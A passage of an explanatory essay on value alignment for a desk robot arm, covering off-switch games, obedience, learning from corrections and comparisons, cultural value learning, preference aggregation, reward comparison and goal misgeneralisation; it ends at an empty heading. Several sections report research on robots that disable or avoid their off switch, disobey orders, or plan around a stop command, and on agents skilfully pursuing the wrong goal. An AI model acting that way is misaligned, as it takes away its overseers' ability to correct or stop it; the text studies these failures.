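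The result depends on her choice carrying information about the plan. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting for her would be pointless. The result also depends on how unsure the robot is. As its confidence that the plan is good rises from 60% to 95%, the benefit of waiting for a faultless person falls from 6 to 0.75. With the fallible person, the benefit turns negative once the robot is more than 86% sure. At 95%, she would have to err less than about 7% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.

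Sometimes the robot should go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool alone. But the robot makes the same calculation when it is confident and wrong. Suppose it puts the chance that its plan is good at 0.95, when the real chance is 0.6. It bypasses the woman, believing this gains her 1.3, but it loses her 3.6.

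### When the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with orders instead of an off switch. A person who sometimes gives bad orders tells a robot what to do, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she really wants. The second kind of robot has to disobey some orders to do better than one that always obeys. If its model of her is right, it does at least as well on average, and the gain eventually grows with the number of bad orders she gives.

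If the robot is missing a feature she cares about, it disobeys too much. Suppose three paths for the cup take 4, 6 and 9 seconds, and she orders the 6-second path because it is the quickest one that avoids the laptop. A robot whose only feature is time will choose the 4-second path if it infers that she likes speed, or the 9-second path if it infers that she likes slowness. No weight on time makes the 6-second path the single best, so the robot will never follow her order, however often she repeats it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features sometimes did worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than the ones that simply obeyed.

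The proposed remedy is to err on the side of obedience. Designers should give the robot too many features rather than too few. The robot should obey every order during a trial period, in this case ten orders, and check whether each one makes sense under some weighting of its features. If too many don't, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In simulation, this worked as well as the ordinary method when the features were complete and better when some were missing.

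*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this test can miss programming errors. Suppose an error makes the robot record "put the cup down" and "drop the cup" as the same action. Whenever she orders it to put the cup down, her order fits its model perfectly, so the robot passes the trial period and then drops cups with full confidence in its model.

In Carey's main example, a robot has a one-in-ten chance of a sign error in its reward function, which may lead it to value an outcome at +54 when it is worth −50 to the person. A robot with this error has no reason to obey an order to stop, because nothing it could believe about the person's values would make stopping look better. The person then does badly on average whatever she orders. If engineers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, she can act in a way that gains her 0.9 on average.

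Hard-coding also has a weakness, because a robot that plans ahead can avoid the situations in which the stop command works. Giving it a large reward for stopping makes it stop when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on fails as soon as avoiding the command brings even a trivial extra reward. Carey concludes that robots need a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. The robot also needs some reason to leave that module in place.

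For a desktop arm, most of this is achievable today. A button that cuts power to the motors works regardless of what the robot estimates, and an arm that plans only paths for cups can't plan to stop someone pressing it. Carey's harder cases require a machine that can reason about its own switch. Even on a desk, though, switching off isn't always worth 0, the value the game assigns it. An arm that goes limp while holding hot coffee above someone's lap could scald them.

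*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) narrowed the original result further. In its model, the robot estimates the person's values from what she communicates. If she is fallible, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about her values, and even uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will leave the switch on. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

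The robot may also know something the person doesn't. Suppose a plan to carry a lidded cup past the laptop is good only if the lid is tight, which it is 40% of the time. The robot can feel whether the lid is tight, but the person can't see it. If the robot always waited for her, she would always stop it, because on average the plan is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −5. Both do best if the robot goes ahead without asking whenever it feels a tight lid. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even robots helping perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown for reasons like this. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game robot does respect shutdown, including a shutdown mechanism that works, a person who never asks for shutdown unnecessarily,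 and a robot that knows everything the person has observed, which would be hard to arrange at a desk and harder in a hospital.

### Pushing, taking over and comparing

A robot that does accept correction still has to work out what the correction means. In Bajcsy and colleagues' experiments with the mug carried too high, a person's push changes the robot's path, and the robot shifts its reward weights towards the new path:

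new θ = old θ + α (φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path))

Here φ is a path's total for each feature and α sets how far one push moves the weights. Suppose the woman pushes the cup down towards the table. The path's height total falls from 3.0 to 1.8, but her push also carries the cup over the laptop for half a second. With α = 1, the weight on height falls by 1.2, as it should, but the weight on time over the laptop rises by 0.5, as if she had wanted the cup there. People can't easily push an arm in a way that changes only one feature, and Merker and colleagues give this as one reason corrections can mislead.

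When a person intervenes by taking over the controls, the timing is informative. If the woman lets the arm move for four seconds and then grabs it, the first few seconds were probably acceptable and the last moment wasn't. Her next movements show a better way to continue. Spencer and colleagues built a learning method on this idea in 2020. The method treats her inaction as evidence, so it depends on her having paid attention. If she was reading her email, the four seconds before she intervened reveal very little, and even an attentive person reacts late.

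Comparisons ask the least of people. The robot shows two paths, A and B, and the woman says which she prefers. Under the noisily rational model, she picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

Each answer is only a yes or a no, so the choice of question matters a lot. With β = 1 and the robot undecided between laptop penalties of 0 and 4, one answer about a detour that adds 2 seconds gives it as much information as watching her make one trip. A question about a detour that adds 10 seconds would be wasted, since she would reject it more than 99% of the time under either penalty. Bıyık, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, combines comparisons, rankings, ratings and language with methods for choosing the most informative question, so that people without training can adapt a robot. But a comparison can't introduce a feature that the robot doesn't have.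 If both paths pass the handwritten letter at the edge of the desk, the robot learns nothing about the letter from her answer.

### Correcting the robot in words

A person can tell a robot in words what its list of features is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX that edits the list when someone complains. If the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model makes up to three kinds of change. It can add a feature for distance to the laptop and write the code that measures it, generalise that feature to cover phones and other electronics, and mask a feature unrelated to the complaint, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations in the usual way.

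In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59 when the problem required a different kind of edit. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores that varied from 0.64 to 0.99. FLEX also performed better over a series of five corrections as the objects on a simulated table changed. The other methods accumulated irrelevant features or followed the latest correction too closely.

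Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant. They watched a simulated arm because some competing methods produced erratic movements that could have been dangerous on a real one. The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended rewards. But the researchers had assigned the preferences and shown each participant the ideal path, so the study tested whether people could pass on a preference they had been given. That is easier than expressing one they had never put into words.

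FLEX uses language only to learn which features matter. If the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further", although those words indicate how much weight to give the distance. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for personal ones. Someone worried about the unsaved thesis on her laptop might not care about coffee near her old phone, and would have to correct the generalisation from laptop to phone.

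### A robot that knows what to ask about

All these corrections depend on the person noticing a problem. Merker and colleagues wanted the robot to find it first. As explained earlier, they give each feature its own β and treat wide variation in a feature between demonstrations as a possible sign that the person neglected it.

Suppose that over five trips the cup's tilt is 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 degrees, and its closest distance to the laptop is 12, 45, 28, 60 and 20 centimetres. The variances are 0.7 square degrees and 377 square centimetres, which can't be compared directly because the units differ. The robot instead compares each variance with those of simulated demonstrators, who between them attend to every possible combination of features. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains what it observed. It considers only the features that the language model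 identified as relevant, because people's paths also vary in how close they come to irrelevant objects, such as an apple.

The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle, for example, distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When learning from them, it gives the laptop a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features, so that it learns about each feature mainly from the trips on which the person was thinking about it.

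A simulated robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person, after receiving ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. When it was given up to five more demonstrations, it generally learned the reward faster by asking about the features it had detected as neglected than by asking about random ones. It did nearly as well as when it asked about the features the researchers knew were neglected.

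The team then ran a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, which participants moved by hand. Everyone knew that the robot should keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in which it simply asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would carry the mug, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, and the researchers measured how much these improved the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

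| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its own movement | −0.016 |

Only naming the feature helped, and the difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant. But it was about 4% of the scale, and most of it came from how the robot used the demonstrations. The special β values applied only when the robot had named a feature, because only then was it clear what people were focusing on. When the researchers applied these values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without them, demonstrations given after a named feature made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. Asking therefore helped mainly by identifying which feature the demonstrations were about.

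The robot always named the right feature in the study, so the study didn't test the detector with real people. Asking about the wrong feature could do harm, because the robot would then discount what the new demonstrations showed about everything else, including the feature people had actually neglected.

The question was also ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to keep the mug as far away as possible. Others thought they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and moved it closer than they otherwise would have. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's movement first, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked to see the movement often said it gave them something concrete to fix. A robot could name the feature and show its movement, and could begin by asking whether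 the laptop matters at all, which Merker and colleagues suggest as a next step. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop could then skip three demonstrations.

### Learning in both directions

A person can correct a robot well only if she has some idea of what it has learned so far. In 2022, Yuan and colleagues studied this with robots that explained themselves while learning their user's priorities. According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the robots tried to learn the true reward function from the user's corrections, while the user updated her idea of what they had learned and adjusted her corrections to match. Yuan and colleagues measured how close the robots came to the user's values and how well she could estimate the robots' values. They found evidence that both the robots and the user learned, according to *Evaluating the Impact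 of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

In the assistance game, this helps the person decide what to teach the robot next. If the woman can see that the robot already avoids the laptop, she can use her next correction for the letter. An explanation that sounds right but doesn't match the weights the robot uses would lead her to stop correcting a mistake that was still there.

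## Deciding whose values to learn

So far the arm has served one woman at one desk. In most offices it would carry coffee for several people, and its manufacturer would sell the same model in many countries. Somebody has to choose whose behaviour it learns from, and what it should do when those people want different things. One proposal is to let a machine learn from whatever community it works in, much as a child does.

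### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs in neighbouring kitchens have 60 seconds to make onion soup, and each scores 10 points per soup. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for them. The left chef can help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but loses cooking time. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a bot, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

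The researchers recruited 300 US adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, everyone played on the left. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, while White participants shared 0.14.

The researchers then divided the first round into 2,958 deliveries, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. Only 476 ended at the bridge. The researchers used a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL to train one reward function on the Latino players' deliveries and another on the White players'. For comparison, they trained a third on shared onions only and a fourth on onions that players kept.

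They compared the four agents by dividing the average reward for carrying an onion to the bridge by the average reward for carrying it to one's own stove. This sharing ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino players than for the one trained on White players, and both fell between the two extremes. The University of Washington's announcement says that the first agent gave away more onions, but the ratio compares learned rewards, not onions given away. The order stayed the same in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder.

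The last test replaced onions with money. An agent started with 5 units and its neighbour with 2. Both lost 1 or 2 units at every step and received occasional pay, which was much higher for the agent. At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its money or give 1 unit away. The researchers set the weight on "I have money" to 1 and took the weight on "the other has money" from the onion game. The agent trained on Latino players, with a weight of 0.27 from that game, donated more often than the one trained on White players, with a weight of 0.08.

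### A value or a habit?

The donation result is weaker than it looks. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, had objected that IRL ties a reward function to the setting in which the machine learned it. Oliveira and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding themselves that an onion in the other chef's hands corresponds to money in the neighbour's account. That made the direction of the result almost certain, because if two perfect planners differ only in how much weight they give to the neighbour's money, the one with the larger weight will never leave the neighbour worse off on that measure.

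No people played the donation game either, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a mismatch with real people would mean the agent was culturally misaligned. They cite Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when it was framed as a local gift-giving tradition.

The behaviour in the onion game was also easy to change. In the second round, everyone moved to the harder kitchen, and half of them, chosen at random, played with a bot that shared. In the third round, back in the left kitchen, the people who had been helped shared about twice as much as in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute of receiving help therefore made about as much difference as belonging to one group or the other. The difference between the groups was statistically significant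 only in the first round, which supplied all the training data.

Being generous lowered participants' scores but not their pay, which didn't depend on the score. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. The researchers say gender may also have influenced sharing, but the agents learned from each group's deliveries without adjusting for it.

The list of features also left out the bot's calls for help, though it included such things as the chef's position and who was holding an onion. If a player shared because the bot asked, the reward function couldn't represent that reason. The sharing would be attributed to something else, and kindness, fairness and obedience would be hard to tell apart.

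So the agents learned how readily each group shared onions in one kitchen, in a form that a planner could use in others. They learned more than a habit to copy, because a planner can still find the bridge when somebody moves it. But a value guides choices across many situations, and the experiment recorded human choices in only one. Researchers could better test whether the agents learned a value by inviting the same people back to play the donation game with real money and checking whether the agents predicted their gifts.

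Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's announcement that companies could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. That could easily go wrong for an office robot, because a person's group is a poor predictor of how much that person shares. The standard deviations in the first round were 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, two to three times the gap between the averages. A robot that expected every Latino user to be generous would be applying a stereotype.

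### What a value means and how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model individuals instead. They separate *value grounding*, which specifies what a value means in a particular setting, from a person's value system, which gives the weights on those values. The onion game mixes the two together. For drivers choosing a route, efficiency might mean a short travel time and sustainability might mean low fuel use, with each driver weighting the two differently.

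In their worked example, a short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. A highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

city centre: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

so the driver takes the highway. Anyone who judged the driver's priorities from this one choice would probably get them backwards.

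The method first learns the groundings from people who compare routes on one value at a time, saying for example how much more comfortable one is than another. It then watches each driver and uses IRL to find the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on a simulated network of 714 road segments with three values: sustainability, comfort (which they grounded in slower roads) and efficiency. From 7,000 simulated comparisons, the system learned the groundings almost perfectly. It then reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers, but it didn't always recover their weights. Here are three of them, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

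| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement on random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver does not care about sustainability, but the system gave sustainability about 15% of the weight because faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel. The error is harmless as long as the robot only chooses routes in this network. It would matter if the driver bought an electric car, or if somebody read the weights as a description of the driver's character.

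The drivers in this test always chose the best route by their own weights, which real drivers don't always do. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. In the onion game, a player who uses the first meaning owes the other chef nothing until the other chef has helped, while a player who uses the second should share from the start. A system with only the second meaning would rate the first player as caring less about fairness.

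### What people do and what they ought to do

Even if a robot learned exactly what people value, it could still be wrong to act on those values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that facts about what people do or believe can't settle what anyone ought to do, because people could be mistaken. People's behaviour can reveal preferences for things that harm them, or for controlling or hurting others. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. If colleagues have always served one woman last, she may have stopped showing that she minds, and a robot that learned from her behaviour would keep serving her last.

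*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop selling a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer. Buying it gains the customer $30. Stealing it gains $60, minus a penalty of $100 if the shop catches the thief, so stealing gains more on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A robot that learns its rewards from successful thieves will learn to shoplift. If a guard raises the chance to 50%, selfish customers start paying, and the robot can't distinguish them from honest ones until the guard leaves.

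Robots can learn prejudice in the same way. If people in an office bring coffee to the men first, a robot that can tell men from women may learn to do so too. A robot that can't tell them apart may still learn to start at the head of the table, if the men usually sit there. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge the danger, noting that children pick up racial biases from watching adults. They suggest filtering both what the machine learns from and what it does. But a filter requires a standard for what counts as discrimination, and people can't get that standard from the behaviour they want to filter.

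### Learning a preference without adopting it

In a workshop slide, Russell (2017) describes people as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", among other things, but he argues that a robot can learn what a person wants without coming to want it too. In a passage Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, a Noema Magazine article, Russell calls "putting in values" a mistake. He proposes instead that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

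A commenter in the online discussion *Help understanding preferences and evil* adds that people usually lie and steal as a means to something else. A machine that understood their aim could help them reach it another way.

This is a good answer to the worry about imitation. A robot that knows its user wants a trinket won't start collecting trinkets. But under Russell's principles its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, so it has a reason to help the user get one. Whether it helps with a theft depends on how it counts the shopkeeper. Russell's simplest example is a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose the trinket is worth $60 to the customer and $30 to the shopkeeper, its price is $30, and every dollar counts equally. In a sale, the customer gains $30 and the shopkeeper gains nothing. In a theft, the customer gains $60 and the shopkeeper loses $30. The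 total gain is $30 either way, so the robot has no reason to prefer paying.

Russell could answer that shopkeepers hate theft for reasons beyond the price of the stock, and that everyone is worse off in a town where shops need guards. A machine that had learned this would count both considerations against stealing, but a customer's desire for the trinket could still outweigh them if it were strong enough.

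In his exchange with Gardels, Russell sets a firmer limit, saying that "every time", a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. Few people would disagree, but this is a moral judgement that a machine couldn't reach just by predicting what each person prefers. Russell also accepts that somebody has to make trade-offs when a decision affects people with conflicting preferences. His reply explains how a robot can avoid copying bad conduct, but he needs further principles to decide which preferences it should serve.

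### Rules that depend on the past

Some of those principles may have to be rules. Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL can't capture many moral and social norms, because it usually assumes that a reward depends only on the current situation, the action and what happens next. With such rewards, there is always a best policy that takes the same action whenever a situation recurs.

Suppose two colleagues agree that the arm will alternate each morning between serving one of them first and serving the other first. Every morning looks the same to the robot, with two empty cups and the arm at rest, but the right action is the opposite of yesterday's. A reward based only on that situation can favour one colleague or treat them equally, but it can't require the arm to alternate. Arnold and colleagues make the same point with a three-state example, in which any fixed policy breaks the norms half the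 time. Kasenberg gives the example of rent, which you have to pay today only if you haven't already paid it this month.

An engineer can solve any one of these cases by adding a fact to the state, such as who went first yesterday, but a robot learning the rule by watching doesn't know which fact to add. Keeping track of twenty yes-or-no facts about the past would turn each situation into about a million. If the robot recorded everything, no situation would repeat, and it would have nothing to generalise from. This problem is serious for a robot that has to discover norms from scratch, but much smaller where engineers already know which rules matter.

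Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which people write norms in formal logic and the robot maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy those norms. In their grid example with two goals, a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach, so the robot learns to go to the other, even if the forbidden goal offers a higher reward. People could teach such norms in words, and software might also infer them from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

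This way, saving a few seconds can't outweigh a norm against scalding people. Norms can still conflict with each other. For example, opening a fire hydrant in a heatwave cools the neighbourhood's children, but may break water restrictions if there is also a drought. People also have to agree on which norms to write down.

### Three colleagues and one laptop

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share the arm, which has learned how each of them rates three paths. The short path crosses Cleo's laptop, the middle path passes beside it, and the long path stays well away from it.

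| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Cleo | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In a vote, the short path wins because Ana and Ben both choose it. Adding up the scores leads to the middle path, and giving priority to whoever does worst leads to the long one. Observing people more won't show which method to use.

The total also depends on a scale that the robot can't learn from behaviour. If the robot halves all of Cleo's scores and assumes that she chooses twice as reliably, it predicts the same choices. But the short path now has the higher total, 18 to 17.5.

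Voting avoids this problem, but majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks the paths short, middle, long; Ben ranks them middle, long, short; and Cleo ranks them long, short, middle. Majorities then prefer short to middle, middle to long, and long to short. Gabriel cites work by Kenneth Arrow and others showing that any rule for consistently combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

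Pooling recordings from different people also combines their values, though engineers may not think of it that way. Oliveira and colleagues pooled deliveries, so a player who handled fifteen onions counted three times as much as one who handled five.

How much agreement a robot needs depends on what its designers are aiming for. Gabriel calls alignment *minimalist* if it ties a machine to some plausible account of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. *Maximalist* alignment aims for the correct or best account, for a whole society or the world. Ana, Ben and Cleo probably agree already that the arm must not scald anyone, which meets much of the minimalist aim but doesn't settle which path is best.

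Gabriel doubts that anyone could persuade everyone else of a single moral theory, so he looks for fair ways to choose principles. One is to build on what people with different beliefs already accept, with human rights as the main candidate. Rights against harm have wide support but leave most choices open, while rights to receive things give more guidance and have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret and justify them.

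Another approach, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to work out what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone who might be Cleo has a good reason to reject the short path. Gabriel suggests that people in this position would want safety and probably some human control, and might give priority to the worst off. But the choice is imaginary, so the answer depends partly on who imagines it. Actual votes and discussion have the advantage that people have endorsed the result.

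The three colleagues could combine these approaches. They could first agree on a few prohibitions that no score can outweigh. Within those limits, the arm could follow each person's preferences on trips that affect nobody else. For shared trips, the colleagues could vote once on a procedure, such as taking turns, instead of voting on every cup.

Such an agreement would be harder to reach between a patient and a surgeon, or among pupils, parents and schools, because some of these people know more or have more power than others. Even the colleagues' agreement wouldn't last forever. If Cleo leaves and her replacement brings a guide dog that sleeps under the long path, they will have to decide again. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025), a review of 172 papers, concludes that value alignment is an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting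 demands of different groups.

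## Checking what the robot has learned before relying on it

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have agreed on a procedure and the arm has finished learning. Somebody still has to find out what it learned before it carries hot coffee past people on its own. It makes sense to start with the quickest and safest checks. An engineer can read the learned weights, compare the reward function with others, set tests that separate rival explanations, run the arm in simulation, and only then let it work with a person watching. Finding a fault in the weights takes a minute, and it may prevent the arm from ruining Cleo's laptop during the last check.

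### Reading the weights

If the reward is a weighted sum, an engineer can look for weights with the wrong sign or an odd size. For instance, after the clumsy push that taught the arm a reward for being over the laptop, the positive weight would reveal the error. To judge a weight's size, the engineer has to consider its units, since −0.1 per centimetre and −10 per metre are the same weight.

Sensible-looking weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because the list of weights doesn't show which features are missing. Conversely, a shaped reward can look absurd and still produce the right paths.

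A neural network has no readable list, but one alternative is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action. The agent learned to consistently cross a grid to a goal that was always in the top right corner, with lava always in the same place. Its tree showed that it hadn't learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one might have expected from its tree.

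### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a robot on it and watching the result. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case where this fails. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the user's last choice.

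Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions without training anything. It first removes any shaping by replacing the reward for each move from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·m

where m(s) is the average reward for moves out of s and m is the average for all moves. In the earlier shaping example, every move that ended over the laptop gained 12 points and every move that began there lost 12. That lowers m for "over the laptop" by 12 relative to the other states, so the formula takes the extra points back out.

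EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of moves, and turns it into a distance:

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and scale, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. *STARC* (2023) generalizes this approach.

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. The best route is the same under both when every move goes as planned, so you couldn't tell them apart by watching a robot on a dry floor. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, and on a slippery floor one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from the edge.

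A small distance also limits how much a robot can lose by following the wrong reward, even if its actions start to have different effects. But the limit is loose: with γ at 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the typical size of a reward.

In a simulated maze, two policies, each trained alongside a learned reward, scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained from scratch on those learned rewards scored −27 and −31. Anyone who had watched only the original policies would have approved both rewards, but their distances from the true reward were 0.57 and 0.78, compared with less than 0.07 for two better rewards.

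EPIC can miss errors in places that the chosen moves don't reach. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when they used moves from random wandering. The distance rose to 0.40 when they used a mixture of random and expert moves, which reached the spot.

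The bigger difficulty is that nobody has the true reward for a real office. Engineers can still compare the rewards that different methods learned from the same people, and Gleave and colleagues suggest trusting those that agree. But the methods could agree on a wrong reward if they all used a feature list that left out Cleo's laptop.

### Keeping the skill and losing the aim

In a new setting, a robot may fail to do anything sensible, as when an arm drops a cup, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation* and consider it potentially more dangerous, because the machine's skill helps it to reach bad outcomes.

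Their best-known demonstration uses the video game CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles just as well but generally ran past the coin to the end.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a program that just moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent had mostly been picking up coins that happened to be in its way. The researchers then used their company's algorithm to generate two candidate rewards, and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. With that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

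More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

An arm that had learned to avoid the stapler instead of the laptop beside it would have the same fault. A tester could put the two at opposite ends of the desk and see which one the arm avoids.

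Testing on randomly chosen desks is a poor substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) focuses on situations that separate the true goal from its stand-in and are very rare in training but common in use. If the stapler and laptop are apart on one desk in 200, a random sample of 50 desks has a 78% chance of including no such desk.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied how to test a machine's values with as few questions as possible. They proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments. But a robot trained by behaviour cloning may have no consistent reward to test. People can also test only the explanations of a robot's behaviour that they have thought of. Langosco and colleagues, for example, had to run further experiments to check that their agent had learned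 to move to the right rather than towards the tall wall at the end of each level.

### Asking a robot for a different object

The newest results from real robots are worse than those from the coin game. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in six real scenes. Without changing the scene, they asked the robot for a different object that it could see and reach.

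| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with the old object | 74.2% | 90.8% |
| Completed the task with the requested object | 5.8% | 3.3% |

These robots could still grasp and carry, but they did it with the wrong object. This is the same pattern as goal misgeneralisation, though not strictly an example of it, because the robots learned from demonstrations rather than from a reward.

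Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. On simulated tasks of this kind, the same two models and two others succeeded at least 98% of the time with the original instructions. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the models still completed the original task in 49% to 87% of trials. In a group of tasks set in one kitchen, where the scene doesn't show which task to do, an unrelated sentence cut success to between 4% and 12%. The models probably learned to rely on the instruction only when the scene wasn't enough to identify the task, which is also why placing coins at random helped in CoinRun.

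Looking inside the models could have been falsely reassuring. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy, even though the request rarely determined what the robot picked up. An engineer who found "mug" represented inside the arm's network would still have to check that the arm fetches the mug.

### Simulation, then supervision

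A simulator lets engineers test spills and collisions without hurting anyone, and run enough trials to measure success rates reliably. According to *RoboLab* (2026), when a robot's success rate on a task is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and about 10 after a hundred. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

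*CORE-RL* (2026) proposes a rule for using such results. Engineers choose the highest failure rate they will accept, run the policy with noise added to its observations and actions, and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. They approve the policy only if the bound is below their limit.

The bound applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator treats coffee as a solid block, an arm that jerks to a stop will pass the test even if it would spill real coffee. Simulated colleagues may also stand still more than real ones do. Engineers can run some of the same situations on the real arm to estimate how wrong the simulator is. Real trials are the most trusted test, but they are too expensive to run in large numbers. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses this problem.

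In the last check, the arm works in the office while someone watches with a hand near the stop button. The engineers should count each intervention as a failure, or at least examine it as a possible failure. Otherwise an attentive supervisor makes the arm look safer than it is. People may also behave differently during the trial, for example by moving their laptops before the arm arrives.

### How little a clean record proves

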